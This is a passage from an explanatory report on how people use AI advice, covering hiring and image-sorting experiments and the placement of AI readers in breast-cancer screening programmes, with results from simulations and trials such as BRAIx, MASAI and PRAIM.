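(The predictions use the average acceptance rates from *Beyond AI advice* and independent errors, and treat the last AI as perfect.)

The formula's prediction is almost exactly right for the 75% AI but nearly four points too high for the 85% AI. Recruiters with the better AI may have relied on it more and examined applications less carefully, which would explain the gap. Dell'Acqua concludes that the best combined performance may sometimes require a worse AI.

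The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The one-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.5). That p-value implies that the better AI could plausibly have made recruiters anything from 4 points less accurate to 2 points more accurate than the worse one did. The worse AI's advantage was clearer on a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline significant (p of 0.05 to 0.06).

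The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI took about 50% longer. This doesn't quite show that the better AI made people pay less attention, because a less reliable AI may have made them more careful, or it may just have given them more conflicting information to think about. The number of sections they opened in each application didn't differ significantly between the groups.

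Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the two AIs were described differently in more than their accuracy figures. The better AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that the numbers made little difference, in which case describing the better AI more cautiously might remove the problem. He also notes that the 85% AI alone would have been more than ten points more accurate than the recruiters who used it. For this task, involving recruiters at all was a bigger mistake than their relying on the AI too much.

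Even the model that Dell'Acqua built to explain the effect predicts only a small one. In the model, a recruiter sees the AI's signal and examines the application herself only if following the signal would leave too high a chance of error. When she examines an application, she always gets the right answer. A better AI produces more signals that look safe to follow, so she examines fewer applications and lets some errors through. Her accuracy is perfect with a useless AI, because she examines everything, and with a perfect AI, but it is lower in between.

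Suppose half the candidates are good enough to interview. Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% then has these effects:

| Chance of error she accepts without examining the application | Her accuracy with the 75% AI | Her accuracy with the 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| 30% | 91.0% | 92.9% |

In the top row, the share of applications she doesn't examine rises from 20% to 51%, but her accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. In the bottom row, the better AI makes her more accurate. Reduced effort can therefore cancel out much of an AI's improvement without making the final decisions worse.

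Recruiters with the near-perfect AI went against it on about 15% of applications and were almost always wrong when they did, even though their instructions stated that its recommendations were correct more than 99% of the time and they could check this in practice. They made only about 45% fewer mistakes than recruiters who had no AI. More experienced recruiters gained 11 points from this AI, while less experienced ones gained 17.

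### When the employer can see who follows the AI

People may also reject good advice because of how accepting it might look to others. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 US workers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". They chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then keep their answer or switch to the AI's.

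A human-resources specialist would score the workers, and the best could be invited back at double the pay. The specialist would see how accurate each worker was and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist's instructions were to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the AI.

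| | Only accuracy visible | Use of the AI also visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, when it differed from theirs | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The differences in switching and in final accuracy are both significant at the 1% level. For every three switches that the workers avoided, they lost about two right answers. They weren't more selective about which advice to reject. When Almog cancelled the same proportion of the first group's switches at random, the gain from AI fell to almost exactly that of the second group. In signal detection terms, being watched made people more reluctant to switch but no better at telling good advice from bad, much as answering first did for the radiologists.

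This reluctance reduced accuracy so much because the workers' initial accuracy was low, about 55%. The AI was so much more accurate that they should have accepted nearly all of its advice. The models would also predict that both groups do worse than the AI alone, as they did on average. With a weaker AI, the same reluctance might not have reduced accuracy at all.

Almog's model describes a worker who is trying to get the best score. If the specialist cares only about accuracy, she should switch whenever she is less sure of her own answer than the AI's 85%. If she expects to lose points for switching, she should do so only below a lower threshold:

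$$\tau^* = \kappa - \lambda$$

Here $\kappa$ is the AI's accuracy and $\lambda$ is the penalty for one more switch, measured in right answers.

How workers score one another gives an idea of the penalty. Almog asked returning workers to do this, with pay that depended on picking people who would be accurate. They took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of switching and added about one for each extra point of accuracy. If $\lambda$ is 0.36, a worker should take the AI's answer only when she is less than 49% sure of her own, so someone who was 70% sure would keep her answer even though the AI was more likely to be right. The workers didn't keep their own answers nearly that often, so they may have expected a smaller penalty from the specialist.

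Half of the workers whose AI use was visible also learned that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform. Despite this reassurance, they switched just as rarely as the others. Workers were more than twice as likely to choose public feedback that emphasised confidence in their own judgement if the feedback might also reveal heavy use of AI.

The workers were freelancers doing a short, simple task for a new employer, so the effect could be smaller in a hospital where colleagues have known each other for years. It could also be larger, because a radiologist has more of a reputation to protect and her employer may judge her on more than accuracy. Either way, it makes reviewers harder to monitor. If a clinic tries to catch dermatologists who approve everything by tracking how often each one disagrees with the AI, the others may reject correct advice to look independent. The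 clinic can avoid part of this problem by planting both AI errors and cases where the AI is right and the dermatologist is likely to be wrong, and scoring her on both.

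## What has breast-cancer screening shown about where to place the AI?

Many breast-screening programmes already use something close to the hybrid confirmation tree, with a person in every position. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) independently, and a third decides if they disagree. Researchers can put an AI in one of those positions and compare the result with the ordinary service. They can also count many of the misses by tracking interval cancers, which appear after a clear result but before the next screening. A programme that misses more cancers should have more interval cancers. Cancer is rare, at under 1% of screenings in Victoria, so any trial has to be very large.

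### Where the AI can go

| Placement | What the AI does | Who still reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reader replacement | Takes the place of one of the first two readers | One radiologist, plus another if she and the AI disagree |
| Triage | Sends high-risk scans to two readers and the rest to one | At least one radiologist on every scan |
| Automatic clearing | Clears the lowest-risk scans and, in some versions, recalls the highest-risk women | Two radiologists on the remaining scans |
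| Safety net | Alerts a radiologist who has called a suspicious scan normal | Two radiologists on every scan |
| Third reader | Sends suspicious scans to a final discussion even if both radiologists cleared them | Two radiologists on every scan |

Reader replacement is a hybrid confirmation tree, except that the last reader usually sees the earlier opinions. Automatic clearing is selective automation, and the safety net is an advisor that gives its output only after the person has answered. Under triage, the AI determines how many people read a scan but never decides the case. In any of these placements, the AI can also mark suspicious areas on the image, which *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* calls a concurrent overlay.

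### The same scans through different pathways

An Australian project, described in BreastScreen Victoria's *BRAIx*, compared several placements for an AI it had built by simulating them on 149,105 screenings from 2016 to 2019. The AI is now several years old, so the differences between placements matter more than the absolute figures.

| Pathway | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
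| Average single radiologist | 66.3% | 95.6% | |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | None |
| Two radiologists and a third for disagreements | 79.8% | 96.0% | Baseline |
| Reader replacement | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| Automatic clearing and recall | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| Triage, with 90% of scans read once | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |

The AI outperformed the average radiologist but not the full human pathway. Replacing a reader with the AI found 33 more cancers than that pathway and recalled 354 fewer healthy women. Automatic clearing and recall found 25 more cancers and recalled 779 fewer healthy women, with far less human work. Triage did worse than ordinary double reading because it removed one reader from most scans without helping the other.

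The results for reader replacement depend on how good the third reader is. Real third readers in Victoria flagged 97.5% of the cancers that reached them and cleared only 56.3% of the healthy women. They knew that the first two readers had disagreed and could see what each had found. The BRAIx researchers gave their simulated third reader the same error rates. They warn against using the judgements of ordinary first or second readers in place of the third reader's, as Berger and colleagues did in their replays, because a cancer that is hard for one ordinary reader is hard for the others too. The 97.5% figure may be too high, though, since a cancer that third readers wrongly cleared counts as a miss only if it surfaced before the next screening.

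Even with such a sensitive third reader, the pathway missed almost 18% of cancers. The third reader never sees a scan that both the AI and the first radiologist have cleared, and the published figures imply that both missed about 17% of cancers. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 8%, and the pathway would have missed fewer than 10%.

### If the AI sways the readers

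The figures so far assume that the AI never influences a radiologist. In further simulations, readers switched to the AI's answer in up to half of disagreements. They switched only when the AI was right in one version, only when it was wrong in another, and equally often in both cases in a third.

| Pathway | Readers accept only correct advice | Readers accept only wrong advice | Readers accept both equally |
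|---|---|---|---|
| Reader replacement | Fewer false alarms, about as many cancers found | Sensitivity falls below ordinary double reading at about 30% acceptance | The same |
| Triage | Sensitivity rises to about 83% | Sensitivity falls to about 73% | Little change |
| One radiologist with AI advice | Sensitivity rises to about 75% | Sensitivity falls to about 63% | Sensitivity rises towards the AI's 75% |

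Triage catches up with ordinary double reading if readers accept 15% of the AI's correct advice and none of its wrong advice. If they accept 50% of the correct advice, triage finds more cancers than reader replacement did when the AI's advice had no influence on readers. But triage is also the most vulnerable to wrong advice, because every reader can see the AI's advice, while only the third reader sees it under reader replacement.

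Automation bias helps a radiologist who works alone, because this AI performs better than she does. But it does harm when the AI replaces a reader, because it gradually reduces a strong three-reader system to the AI's judgment alone.

### The Swedish trial

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

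| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(Counts from NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*.)

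Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

NDTV reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but this could easily be due to chance, as the 95% interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% with AI support, and it narrowly succeeded. Still, cutting reading by almost half without a large increase in interval cancers is useful for a service that is short of radiologists.

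The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain some of the gap. The other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, or might never have made the woman ill (overdiagnosis). The European position paper says a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though the trial reports these differences only descriptively.

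The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* lists further limits. The trial used one AI and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. It also tested triage and markings together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

### The German rollout

PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's screening programme, is larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI.

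The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist. A safety net covered the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these scans normal, the AI highlighted the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Two people still read every scan, and in Germany, if either one flags a case, it goes to a consensus conference.

In the AI group, the safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader may have flagged some of them. The scans tagged normal led to 1,905 recalls and only 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than 3 for the safety net.

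The comparison with screening without AI is less certain because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI's viewing software. Some used it to read the scans the AI had tagged normal, then returned to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This shifted cancers into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for it by giving most weight to scans that their two readers were about equally likely to read with or without the AI.

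| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The statistical adjustment raises the gain in detection from about 8% to 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). It also turns a 16% increase in recalls into a slight decrease, so the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the adjustment. In a placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the adjustment works, the researchers found a difference of 0.8%, but with an interval of about 11 points either side. Even after the adjustment, the study would understate the AI's benefit if radiologists took the most suspicious scans back to their old viewer.

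More than half of the extra detections in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. Data on interval cancers, which would help show whether PRAIM's extra detections mattered, were not yet available when the study was published.

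Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on other scans. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so they couldn't determine how much time the AI saved. They calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, reading would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

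### Did the simulation get it right?

The simulation's estimate of the reads saved by triage, 46%, was close to the 44% measured in MASAI. The estimate is mostly arithmetic, since reading 90% of scans once and 10% twice takes 110 reads per 100 women instead of 200. Predicting accuracy is harder. For reader replacement, the best comparison is ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the same women's scans went through both kinds of reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* summarises its results.

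| Placement | Cancers found: simulated | Cancers found: prospective study | Unnecessary recalls: simulated | All recalls: prospective study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader replacement | +3% | +4% (ScreenTrustCAD) | −6% | −4% |
| Triage | −3% | +29% (MASAI) | +7% | About +10% |
| Automatic clearing | +2% | +17% (PRAIM, if nobody had read scans tagged normal) | −13% | −15% |

(Changes relative to double reading without AI. MASAI's recall figure comes from an interim analysis of 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, in which recalls were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.)

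The simulation's recall predictions were roughly right for all three placements, but its detection prediction was right only for reader replacement, where the AI and the first radiologist work separately. The simulated figures in the table assume that the AI does not influence readers, whereas MASAI's radiologists saw markings on the scans and PRAIM's saw safety-net alerts. The most likely explanation is that the markings and alerts helped radiologists find cancers, which fits the simulation's finding that triage depends heavily on how readers respond to advice.

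Simulations on old records also miss part of an AI's benefit, because they count a flagged cancer as a false alarm if nobody diagnosed it before the next screening. MASAI's control group had 355 known cancers, of which double reading found 262. A simulation on those records could have credited the AI with the 11 interval cancers it seems to have prevented, but not with the other extra detections. Sensitivity would have risen from 74% to 77%. The Australian simulation predicts a similar gain, 3.4 points, if readers accept half of the correct advice and none of the wrong advice. The match is rough because the countries, AI systems and recall habits differ.

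The simulation didn't account for people missing more targets when targets are rare, which should have made it too optimistic about triage. In the Victorian data, the 10% of scans with the highest AI scores contained 82% of the cancers. After triage, about 7% of the scans with two readers would show cancer, compared with 0.2% of those with one. Wolfe, who ran the hospital experiment with added cancers, raises the same issue in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). MASAI found more cancers overall, so any loss from this effect was smaller than the gains from the rest of the system.

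### When the AI misses the cancer

Wrong predictions badly misled the nursing students, and radiologists may be just as vulnerable. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists. Each rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

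| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. A hospital with an accurate AI might therefore not notice how poorly its junior staff would cope with the AI's mistakes. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every scan, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without one. They also had to choose an exact category, which is harder than deciding whether to recall a woman.

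In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 scans without AI and read them again with a commercial AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these scans when using the AI.

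The same readers did better on healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. They may have dismissed weak prompts. In one example reproduced by AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked a healthy woman's scan with suspicion scores of only 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked an area for recall fell from six to two. Alternatively, readers may have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The design can't rule this out because everyone read without AI first.

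Two thirds of the scans showed cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many that the AI had missed, so the experiment doesn't measure the net effect in a clinic. If a screening AI finds 75% of cancers, and a radiologist who uses it loses 32 points of sensitivity on the other 25%, her overall sensitivity falls by 8 points. A gain of about 11 points on the cancers the AI does find would offset this. MASAI and PRAIM could therefore have found higher detection overall even if radiologists became worse at finding the cancers the AI missed.

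Evidence on whether experience protects people from misleading AI output is mixed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study, found that misleading output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced trainees' accuracy stayed about the same. But the readers in Taib and colleagues' study were far more experienced than any trainee, and their sensitivity still fell sharply.

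In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends forming a reading before opening the AI's output, which he calls the easiest protection against anchoring. PRAIM's safety net works in this order, but its normal tags don't, because radiologists could see them before reading the scan. Those tags may have led some radiologists to overlook cancers, and the number overlooked can be determined only from the interval cancers among women whose scans were tagged normal.

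### What changes with the service

The effect of replacing one reader with an AI can depend on which reader it replaces, and the same AI in the same position can give different results in another service. A Danish simulation, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, put an AI in place of either the first or the second reader. Both versions roughly halved the reading workload. Replacing the first reader kept detection about the same, but replacing the second reduced it, because the second readers in that programme were more experienced.

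A cut-off set on past scans may not suit live use either. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past scans from the UK's National Health Service. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which added cancers that were harder to see at screening. The researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate the cut-off because the AI's inputs had shifted.

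A better AI helps some placements more than others. The Norwegian study of AI versions compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. Under triage, the upgrade would send more of the cancers that radiologists can find to two readers. It would help a safety net much less, because a safety net is useful only for cancers that people miss.

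In November 2026, England launched the next large trial of AI as a replacement reader, a £10 million study that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will test AI in place of the second reader at 30 sites (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026).
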